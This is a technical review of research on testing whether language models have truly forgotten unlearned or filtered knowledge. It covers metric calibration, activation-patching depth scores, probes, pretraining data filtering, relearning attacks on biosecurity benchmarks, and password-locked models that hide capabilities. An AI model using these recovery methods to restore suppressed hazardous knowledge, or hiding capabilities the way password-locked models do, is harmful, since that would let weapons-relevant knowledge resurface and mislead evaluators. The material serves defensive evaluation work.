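| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to see before completing the rest word for word | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
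| Truth ratio | Probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Overlap in wording with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K%++ | Whether the model's least confident predictions suggest that it trained on the text | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

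The truth ratio, on which *TOFU*'s forget quality is based, separates the pools better than any other metric but does poorly under relearning. It is good at detecting knowledge that a model expresses but much worse at detecting knowledge that unlearning has suppressed.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) points out a flaw in these formulas. Quantization can lower a model's ROUGE score by damaging its writing, whatever the model knows, and Q counts that drop as perfect stability. The paper's versions penalise changes in both directions. On 150 newly unlearned models, ROUGE scored 0.93 under quantization and 0.20 under relearning. A score of 0.20 would result if relearning raised the unlearned models' ROUGE scores about nine times as much as the retain model's. Extraction strength was again the best of the 12 measures.

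The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of model. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calibration on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text. ROUGE scored 0.87 for faithfulness, 0.99 under quantization and 0.96 under relearning. It ranked second overall to BLEU, another measure of word overlap, and Min-K%++ was again the worst. A calibration on one model and dataset is therefore weak support for using the same metric elsewhere.

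Even with good metrics, how researchers combine them can change which method looks best. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting and general performance, and gradient difference came first. It fell to last when they added a privacy score, which compares each model with the retain model. Gradient difference had caused too much forgetting, with a forgetting score of 0.97 compared with 0.31 for the retain model, which was never trained on the facts. The right target for an unlearned model is the retain model's score, which may be far from the score for maximum forgetting.

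### What a verdict of "forgotten" is worth

An AUC alone doesn't give the chance that a model classed as "forgotten" still holds the knowledge, because that chance also depends on the cutoff and on how likely the knowledge was to remain in the first place.

Suppose a metric misses the knowledge in 25% of models that have it and correctly clears 70% of models that lack it. (Error rates of about this size go with an AUC of 0.8 if the scores in both pools follow normal curves of equal width.) If the odds are even before the test, the chance that the knowledge remains after a verdict of "forgotten" is

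0.25 / (0.25 + 0.70) = 26%

The verdict has roughly halved the chance that the knowledge remains, from 50% to 26%. If the starting chance is 75%, which seems reasonable for a method that retraining has repeatedly reversed, it falls to 52%.

Tuning makes a passing score even weaker evidence of forgetting, because developers often try many settings and keep the one that scores best. If five versions of a model all retain the knowledge, and the metric has an independent 25% chance of missing it in each, the chance that at least one passes is 76%. Errors on similar versions tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but more trials raise it, and Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method. Error rates measured on models that weren't selected for passing will therefore be too low for the model a developer finally reports.

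### Reading an unlearned model with one that still knows

Lee and colleagues also propose a metric of their own, the unlearning depth score, which tests a model's internal activations. It needs three models: a full model trained on everything, a retain model that never saw the forget set, and the unlearned model. It works by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another:

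1. Give the full model a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the key phrase, such as "historical fiction".
2. Run it again, but at one layer replace its residual stream with the retain model's, at the positions where the model predicts the key phrase. Record the fall in log-probability, Δ₁.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's residual stream, and record the fall, Δ₂.
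4. Repeat for every layer, ignore layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less, and combine the rest:

depth = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂/Δ₁) / Σ Δ₁

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A depth of 0 means that the unlearned model's activations serve the full model as well as its own do. A depth of 1 means that they are no more help than those of a model that never learned the fact. The second step is needed because the full model knows the answer and might supply some of it itself.

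The "historical fiction" example comes from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. At layer 13, the retain model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by only 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The depth over all layers was 0.21. The logit lens, which applies the full model's output layer directly to each layer's activations, gave 0.80 on the same example, which would suggest that most of the knowledge had gone. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift the activations so that a fixed readout no longer fits them, but the full model's later layers can still correct for the shift.

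They checked the scale on 1B models that had learned different amounts of the forget set. A model that had seen all of it scored 0.00, one that had seen 90% scored 0.15, and one that had seen half scored 0.50. The retain model scores 1 by construction.

They then compared the depth score with 19 other metrics: the 12 from *OpenUnlearning*, four that rescale membership tests against the retain model, and three that use activations or gradients. The depth score had the highest AUC on the two pools, 0.971. On the 150 unlearned models, after the same filtering for forgetting and general performance, it scored 0.97 under quantization and 0.90 under relearning. Overall, the depth score ranked first at 0.95, followed by the logit lens at 0.90 and extraction strength at 0.88. A measure of how similar two models' representations are ranked last at 0.05. Its value changed sharply after brief fine-tuning.

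A cutoff depth of 0.77 best separated the pools. Lee and colleagues used the usual criteria to pick the best version of each of the eight unlearning methods, and only two of those versions reached 0.77. The RMU version scored 0.67 and the gradient difference version 0.52. The average can also hide large differences between question types. One model trained to answer "I don't know" had a depth of 0.62 on yes/no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type.

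A high depth score doesn't prove that the fact is gone from the weights. The score is also 1 when activations are too scrambled for the full model to use, and RMU scrambles them on purpose. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring general performance to catch excessive damage, but this check could miss damage confined to the forgotten subject. They also tested only on *TOFU*, whose facts models learn during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

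Needing a retain model is a practical problem because, as Miao and colleagues note, a developer who had one could use it and skip unlearning. Lee and colleagues found that omitting step 2 and averaging Δ₂ ranks the 150 models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994). But omitting the step also removes the scale, so the average can show which model forgot most, though not whether any forgot enough.

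Miao and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model with the original open model from before fine-tuning. They measure how much the two models' confidence in key words differs on the forget set, and subtract the difference on similar questions that neither model has seen. Their metric separated retrained from untreated models perfectly, but they calibrated it on only a few models. Because the metric produces a p-value, it also depends on the number of questions, as forget quality does.

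### How an output can hide what the activations hold

A language model's last step multiplies its hidden state by a matrix W to score every possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction v raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so anything the model encodes along v can't be detected from them.

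Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into two bounds. Let S be the sensitive answer and μ the average position of the hidden state along v for each answer, with normally distributed noise of variance τ² around it. Let ε be the most by which a unit step along v departs from raising all scores equally. Then

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

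information about S in the output, given the context ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ is normally distributed. With a variance of 9, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.66 bits about the answer and the output carries at most 0.0013 bits. The first bound doesn't depend on W, so changing W alone can remove almost all information about the answer from the output without changing the hidden state.

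The bounds show that this can happen, but not that it does in any trained model. They also assume an idealised network whose noise is independent of the context, whereas a real network computes its hidden state deterministically from the context. If μ takes only a finite number of values, as it would with a fixed list of answers, its entropy power is zero and the first bound is trivial.

The evidence from real models comes from probes that generate text. For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. On *TOFU*, on a news benchmark and on the biology part of WMDP, these probes often recovered more than appeared in the models' own outputs. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John, one unlearned model answered 2004, while a probe three layers before the end gave the correct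 answer, 2005. The probes also recovered much of the forget-set information from models unlearned with RMU, a method that had passed Li and colleagues' linear probes on WMDP.

However, the probe for Llama-3.2 1B is a new output layer with about 260 million weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well even when the representation lacks the information. If questions about the same author appear in both the training and test sets, training could also teach the probe facts that help it guess the test answers. Training a probe on a model that never saw the forget set would show how much these effects raise the scores, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report this control.

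Even when a probe of the hidden state is more accurate than the model's own answer, the output may still contain the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks the same option, although the score of another option exactly identifies the correct one. Anyone who can see the scores could recover the answer without access to the hidden state.

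### Readable information that the model may not be able to use

A more general objection is that information inside a model may have no effect on what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a system represents from information that its later computations use, and a probe tests only for the first. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching disagreed in an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them changed the prediction, although probes could read little about the count from them.

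The depth score partly answers the objection, because it requires no trained probe and measures whether the full model can use the patched activations to produce the answer. But the full model has its original later layers and keeps its own representation of the question at unpatched positions. The unlearned model's later layers may be unable to use the same activations to produce the answer. A low depth score is therefore evidence that the information survives in a form the original model could use, but weaker evidence about what the unlearned model can do as it stands.

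A model may need little further training to use information that its hidden states encode but its outputs don't yet express. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, early in pretraining, a model's hidden states encode whether a subject is singular or plural before its output layer can express it. Replacing the output layer with the one from the end of training raised accuracy on a grammar task from 80.0% to 92.5%, though the gain depended on the coordinate frame in which the new layer was applied.

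Relearning tests more directly whether a model can use leftover information. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a modest benefit in speech models trained first on German and then only on French. When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models never exposed to it. Cutting out the earliest layers removed this advantage.

For unlearning, the evidence is mixed on whether relearning uses the same information that probes read. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a penalty to NPO, a standard unlearning method. The penalty makes forgotten text harder for probes to recover from the hidden states, so it should also slow relearning if both use the same information. On the news benchmark, the score for reproducing forgotten articles after relearning was 26.8 with the penalty and 41.5 without it. On *TOFU*, the score for forgotten answers after relearning was 20.4 with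 or without the penalty.

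## Models trained without the data, and fine-tuning that fails to restore it

A model that never saw *TOFU*'s fictional authors takes little compute to train, but an equivalent model for real knowledge requires pretraining a large model again on text that omits the subject. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) call such a model the ideal ground truth for any test of what models know. They consider training one too expensive, so they instead calibrate their measure by comparing Harry Potter with the fictional authors.

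In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The null result is that fine-tuning largely failed to give the models trained on the filtered text the missing knowledge.

### The filter and its comparisons

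The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on the subject. The strong version removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase on higher-quality text. The weak version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a trained classifier reviews the flagged documents and removes only some of them, about 5% of the total.

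The unfiltered baseline has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the baseline to compare filtering with suppression after pretraining. This method trains small add-on matrices at several layers to turn the model's activations on forbidden text at right angles to their original direction, while leaving its activations on ordinary text unchanged. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes how a model processes a subject it has already learned.

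Filtering doesn't guarantee that a model will know nothing about the filtered topic. The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, and models can learn from the ones it misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then measured how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. Matching their largest model took about a thirtieth of the original computing power when they had removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when they had removed individual tokens. The model trained on filtered documents thus knew far less medicine than an unfiltered one, but still knew some.

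### Fine-tuning on biology and on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on research papers about the filtered subject for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). Earlier tests of this kind ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps, and the defences usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models were still resistant at the end of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold improvement over the post-training methods.

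They also say 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, though they did not test this.

Another experiment repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The circuit-broken model soon regained its biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text could have taught the circuit-broken model very little of this biology, so most of what it regained must already have been in its weights. The circuit-broken model therefore serves as a positive control, showing that this fine-tuning can bring out hidden knowledge.

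That harmless fine-tuning failed to restore the knowledge is better evidence of its absence than the failure of 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, because those papers can teach new facts as well as uncover old ones. There was also less reason to suspect hidden knowledge in the filtered models to begin with, because they weren't trained to suppress knowledge, as models are in circuit breaking.

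The result may not extend beyond factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning made it comply with harmful requests almost as easily as its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

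### Shortcuts in the test

All these results depend on the biology questions in Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its 1,273 four-option questions. They also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning could raise its score by teaching it to exploit patterns in the answer options.

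O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because they left out those that make no sense without the options.

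| Model | Original test | Shortcut questions only | Shortcut-resistant questions | Questions without choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

On the original test, the strongly filtered model appears to keep about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. On the version without answer choices, it scores no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 27%. But partial knowledge is also harder to detect on that version, because even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance.

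The shortcut-resistant questions don't settle the matter, because the strongly filtered model still scores about 10 points above chance on them. That is roughly six standard errors, so it isn't luck. The model may be using shortcuts that remain, since a question stayed in the set if at least one of the three models had failed to guess its answer. It may also be using general biology to rule out options, or facts that the filter missed.

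Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but higher scores on questions without choices. O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the filtered models' activations that would produce correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on questions without choices. They suspect the search found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

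O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then trained filtered models on the results, hoping to make them more resistant. Scores on the biology tests often went up. Since false papers should not teach true answers, they suspect that the training made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting patterns in the tests. Like a low score, a rise in score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the facts.

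The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that filtering had removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology and left the filtered models unfamiliar with the format. They trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the shortcut-resistant questions, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

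### Answering with the passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter had removed text about one subject but left the models able to read, so they could copy an answer from the abstract without having known it before. They would presumably copy a wrong answer too if the abstract contained one.

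Circuit-broken models, by contrast, did poorly even when the abstract contained the answer, so their low scores without the abstract are weak evidence about what they had stored. The two methods complement each other for safety, because filtering limits what a model knows and circuit breaking limits what it can do with information from a search tool. But no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the passage along with the questions.

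### When a failed recovery counts as evidence

A failed attempt to restore knowledge is informative only if the same attempt would have succeeded on a model that had the knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show how often this condition can fail. They took a small model that had unlearned 20 of the *TOFU* authors and fine-tuned it on the whole dataset, including the forgotten facts, under many settings. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which rises as a model reproduces the answers more readily.

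In one comparison, Chen and colleagues varied only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Two versions of plain gradient descent barely changed any model, and Adafactor damaged the models so badly that little recovery would have been visible, so three of the five optimizers did not amount to an attack. AdamW raised the RMU model's score by 0.099, just short of the 0.10 they require to call a setting effective. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, AdamW raised the same model's score from 0.035 to 0.611. Someone who had tried only the first four settings could have reported that the RMU model resisted relearning under every optimizer tested.

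The table gives some of their results. The pruned model comes from Chen and colleagues' proposed method, which zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The AdamW rows use a lower learning rate than the optimizer comparison.

| Fine-tuning | Never trained on the facts | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Plain gradient descent, 1 epoch | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
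| Adagrad, 1 epoch | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 5 epochs | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| AdamW, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

With enough epochs, or passes through the data, fine-tuning undid every removal method. It also raised the score of the model that had never seen the facts to 0.365, because this fine-tuning teaches them, so that model is the baseline for the others. After one epoch with AdamW, the pruned model scored only 0.05 higher than the baseline model and could have been mistaken for a model without the knowledge. After ten epochs, the difference was 0.39.

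The choice of data mattered as much as the optimizer. One epoch of AdamW left the RMU model at 0.039 when it was trained on the retained authors alone, and at 0.038 when it was trained on the forgotten authors alone. Training on both brought it to 0.461, though the run on the forgotten authors alone also had far fewer optimizer steps.

A recovery test is also informative only if the model lost accuracy in the first place. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text lowered it further, to 53.5%. If resistance means that accuracy doesn't rise after fine-tuning, this model was more resistant than the pruned one, even though it had unlearned almost nothing.

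In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strongly filtered biology model from *Deep Ignorance* at two learning rates. At the lower rate, its accuracy on WMDP biology was still only 48% after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between these two for their 10,000 steps, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the two papers' different outcomes.

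This result weakens the claim that filtered models resist fine-tuning in general, but it is weak evidence that they had the knowledge all along. The unfiltered baseline scores only 53% on the same test, so a filtered model that scores above 60% must have gained something from fine-tuning that pretraining on unfiltered data did not provide. It could have learned facts, become familiar with the format, or got better at using shortcuts.

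### Resistance beyond that of a filtered model

A model can relearn a subject much more slowly than one that was never trained on it, so slow relearning does not measure how little a model knows. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) produced models that relearn this slowly in *DETER*. They pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters on web text, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. At every fiftieth step, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text, using the learning rate and schedule that got it there fastest.

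| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. Every model still reached the target, and the 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens used for the largest DETER model were only 0.01% of its pretraining data.

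Filtering alone leaves some medical knowledge in a model, and gradient ascent may have removed part of it. Before fine-tuning, the largest DETER model was worse than the filtered one at predicting the right answers to medical questions. But the DETER model was trained with gradient ascent on medical documents that the filtered model was never trained on, and this leaves traces of those documents in the weights. The DETER model could therefore contain more information about those documents than the filtered model, even though it relearns medical knowledge more slowly.

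A simple model shows why the number of tokens is ambiguous. Let g be the gap between a model's current loss on medical text and the lowest loss that fine-tuning could reach, and suppose that each token shrinks this gap by the same small fraction k. The number of tokens needed to reduce it from g₀ to a target g* is then about

t = (1/k) · ln(g₀/g*)

A model that knows less has a larger g₀, and one that is harder to train has a smaller k. Reducing k to a twentieth makes t twenty times as large. Increasing g₀ alone would have the same effect only if it raised the ratio g₀/g* to the twentieth power, for example from 2 to about a million. Real learning curves don't follow this formula exactly, but the time to relearn depends on both g₀ and k, so a single measurement can't separate them.

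The shapes of the learning curves give some further evidence. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the RMU models, the medical loss fell steeply at first and then approached the curve for filtering alone, as if fine-tuning had quickly undone the suppression and ordinary learning had taken over. The DETER models' loss fell more gradually and stayed above that curve, which suggests that they learned more slowly as well as starting from a worse position.

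A higher loss before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee slower relearning either. In one variant, pretraining and gradient ascent shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. In the smallest model, this increased the medical loss by 10.99 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two versions then needed almost the same number of tokens to reach the target.

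Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model that resists fine-tuning even though nothing has been removed from it. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the effect of a few weight matrices in certain directions by a large factor α, then inserts extra layers that divide by α in the same directions. Because the two changes cancel, the model's outputs stay almost the same, and scores on general tests moved by at most about one point. But the scaled matrices greatly increase the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is stable only with step sizes of around 1/L or smaller, where L is the largest curvature. When L is very large, steps that small barely change the weights, and larger ones make training diverge.

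Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama 3.1 model that had already unlearned the WMDP biology material and scored about 20%. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy past 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate they tried. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, the model broke down within about 13 steps at every rate, and its accuracy stayed near 20%. SpecDef had removed nothing, however, since multiplying the inserted layers back into their neighbours restores the original matrices. They also prove that an informed attacker can undo any method in the broad class that includes SpecDef, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model.

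A useful control would be to fine-tune a resistant model on a different subject that it also lacks. A SpecDef model should fail to learn that too, which would show that its resistance is not specific to biology. A DETER model might learn the new subject at normal speed, in which case its resistance would be specific to medicine. Even then, the cause could be that less medical knowledge was left, or that its internal representations of medicine had become harder to build on. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question open and suggest studying the representations directly. They also found that, at the smallest size, gradient ascent slowed relearning even in models pretrained on the unfiltered text, which included the medical documents.

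## Telling whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have elicited a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. Suppose two models get 25% on four-choice questions, which is chance, and both get about 90% after the same fine-tuning. Their scores could match even if the first model could already do the task and the second learned it during fine-tuning. The difference matters for safety because a few examples may be enough to bring out an existing capability, while teaching a new one takes data that an attacker may not have.

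The experimenter needs to know how many training steps the same fine-tuning takes, under the same settings, on a model known to have the capability and on one known to lack it. The step count alone can't show whether a model already had the capability, because it also depends on the learning rate and on how easily the model trains. Final accuracy can't show this either, because it is the same whether the model had the capability or learned it during fine-tuning.

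*Password-locked models* provide the first of these baselines. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, such a model scores poorly, but the experimenters know it has the capability.

### Counting the bits that training adds

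Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a model's loss to measure how much information fine-tuning puts into it. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss on that question is −log₂ p bits. This is also the length of the code needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model and can decode the answer using its probabilities. The loss is 2 bits at chance on four options, where p is 1/4, and falls to about 0.2 bits when p is 0.87.

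Suppose Alice wants to give Bob her fine-tuned model without sending its weights. Bob has the untrained model, the training procedure and the questions, but not the answers.

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the current model's probabilities and sends it.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. They do the same with the next question, until Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice.

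The total message length is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data. Because Alice codes each answer before training on it, memorising an answer can't shorten the code for that answer.

Part of this total has nothing to do with learning, since even the finished model is uncertain about new questions. If its average loss on held-out questions is L, then L bits per question remain unexplained. Subtracting them gives the excess description length, or EDL:

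EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on question i just before the model trains on it. Further passes through the data can lower L, but they add nothing to the message.

Suppose two models are fine-tuned on the same 1,000 four-choice questions, and both start at a loss of 2 bits per question and end at 0.2. If the first model's loss drops after 10 questions, the message takes 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits gives an EDL of 18 bits. If the second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 questions, it averages 1.1 bits, so the message takes 1,100 bits and the EDL is about 900. The second model absorbed fifty times as much information, even though both models started and ended at the same loss.

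A low EDL alone doesn't show that the model had the capability before fine-tuning. The table gives results for the same two models when training stops earlier.

| Training questions | First model: final loss | First model: EDL (per question) | Second model: final loss | Second model: EDL (per question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 18 bits (1.8) | 1.98 | 0.09 bits (0.009) |
| 100 | 0.2 | 18 bits (0.18) | 1.82 | 9 bits (0.09) |
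| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18 bits (0.018) | 0.2 | 900 bits (0.9) |

After 100 questions the second model has the lower EDL, because it has barely begun to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. It falls steadily when training elicits a capability, but rises at first when training teaches one. They explain the rise using a task with K separate concepts, each learned from one example. EDL per example rises until the dataset has about 1.79 × K examples, then declines as new examples increasingly repeat concepts the model has already learned.

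### Random labels, telling examples and answer formats

If the answers are random, learning some of them doesn't help with the others. Unless the model overfits, its loss on new questions stays at 2 bits and the EDL is about zero. This makes shuffled answers a useful negative control. But a model that trains for too long can memorise the random answers and become confidently wrong on new questions. If its loss on those questions rose to 3 bits, its EDL would be about −1,000 bits over 1,000 questions. Donoway and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that training has made the model's predictions worse.

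Unrelated facts are much like random labels to a model that has never seen them, which is why Deeb and Roger could detect hidden knowledge by retraining on independent facts. With such facts, an EDL near zero is consistent with the model lacking the knowledge, while a clearly positive EDL suggests that the model already had it. With a skill that generalises, the EDL can be large even if the model lacked the skill before training, because training can teach it.

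A single yes/no example can carry more than one bit of information. Suppose a model treats eight rules for a task as equally plausible, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so learning that "yes" is correct provides 3 bits of information, enough to identify the rule. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation can work this way. A pretrained model may have several skills that fit a prompt, and one example can be enough to identify the right one.

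They overstate this point when they write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even if the label's entropy is small. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. In the example above, the answer is "yes" only one time in eight, so the average label carries about 0.54 bits. The argument about elicitation doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a few bits that help identify a rule can improve the answer to every later question.

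A model may first have to learn an answer format, such as "The answer is X", which is easy and lowers the loss quickly. EDL per example can then fall at first, before the model has learned the task itself, so an experimenter who stops early could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

### What the measure found in trained models

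The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

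Donoway and colleagues summarise some of its results, from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and a model called TinyStories-1B. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily during elicitation and rose at first during teaching. Shuffling the labels brought it close to zero. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that taught a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with operators. This turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the experimenters had taught the skill themselves, they didn't have to guess which tasks the model could already do.

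### How training choices change the count

The same model and data can give different EDLs under different training procedures. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, cutting the learning rate to a tenth keeps the loss high for longer. If the first model in the worked example then needed 100 questions instead of 10 before its loss dropped, its EDL would rise from 18 to 180 bits. That increase is as large as some of the differences produced by teaching a skill beforehand. The researchers consider this dependence on procedure legitimate because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, but they advise using the same procedure when comparing models or tasks.

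Batch size also affects the EDL. Each example's loss is measured before the model updates on its batch, so with batches of 32, the first 32 questions count for 2 bits each. The EDL is therefore at least 32 × 1.8, or about 58 bits, even if the model needed only one example.

The order of the examples also affects a single run, although it doesn't change the expected result when the data are drawn at random. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order throughout or averaging over several orders. The noise can be considerable, because a small EDL is the difference between two much larger numbers, 218 and 200 bits in the worked example. If losses vary by about half a bit from question to question, and the test set also has 1,000 questions, the standard error is roughly 22 bits. An estimate of 18 bits would be easy to tell from 900, but not from the zero expected with random labels.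 Training on 100 questions and testing on 10,000 would reduce the standard error to about 5 bits.

### Faster relearning as a sign of earlier learning

An older method is to compare how quickly a model relearns something with how quickly a matched model learns it for the first time. Psychologists call the difference *savings*. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

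Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" to test for savings in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact had eight possible answers, and Zhou compared four histories:

- **Learned:** the model had trained on the fact.
- **Control:** it had seen the name and the answer equally often, but never together.
- **Wrong:** it had learned a different element for Myrorak.
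- **Fresh:** the fact came from a separate set that the model had never seen.

Zhou then trained the models on about 3,000 other new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. After 100 steps of this training, Zhou fine-tuned them on two sentences stating the original fact and measured how fast the log-odds of the correct answer rose. Zhou rotated each fact through the learned, control and wrong histories, so differences between facts couldn't explain the result.

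Over 192 facts, the average early gain was 0.177 nats larger for learned facts than for controls, so the odds of the right answer grew by about 19% more. The advantage was clear in all three training seeds. The wrong history had no detectable advantage over the control (−0.002 nats), so there was no sign that practice at answering the same question explained the savings. Zhou doesn't take this as proof that practice has no effect, because the competing answer may have interfered with relearning.

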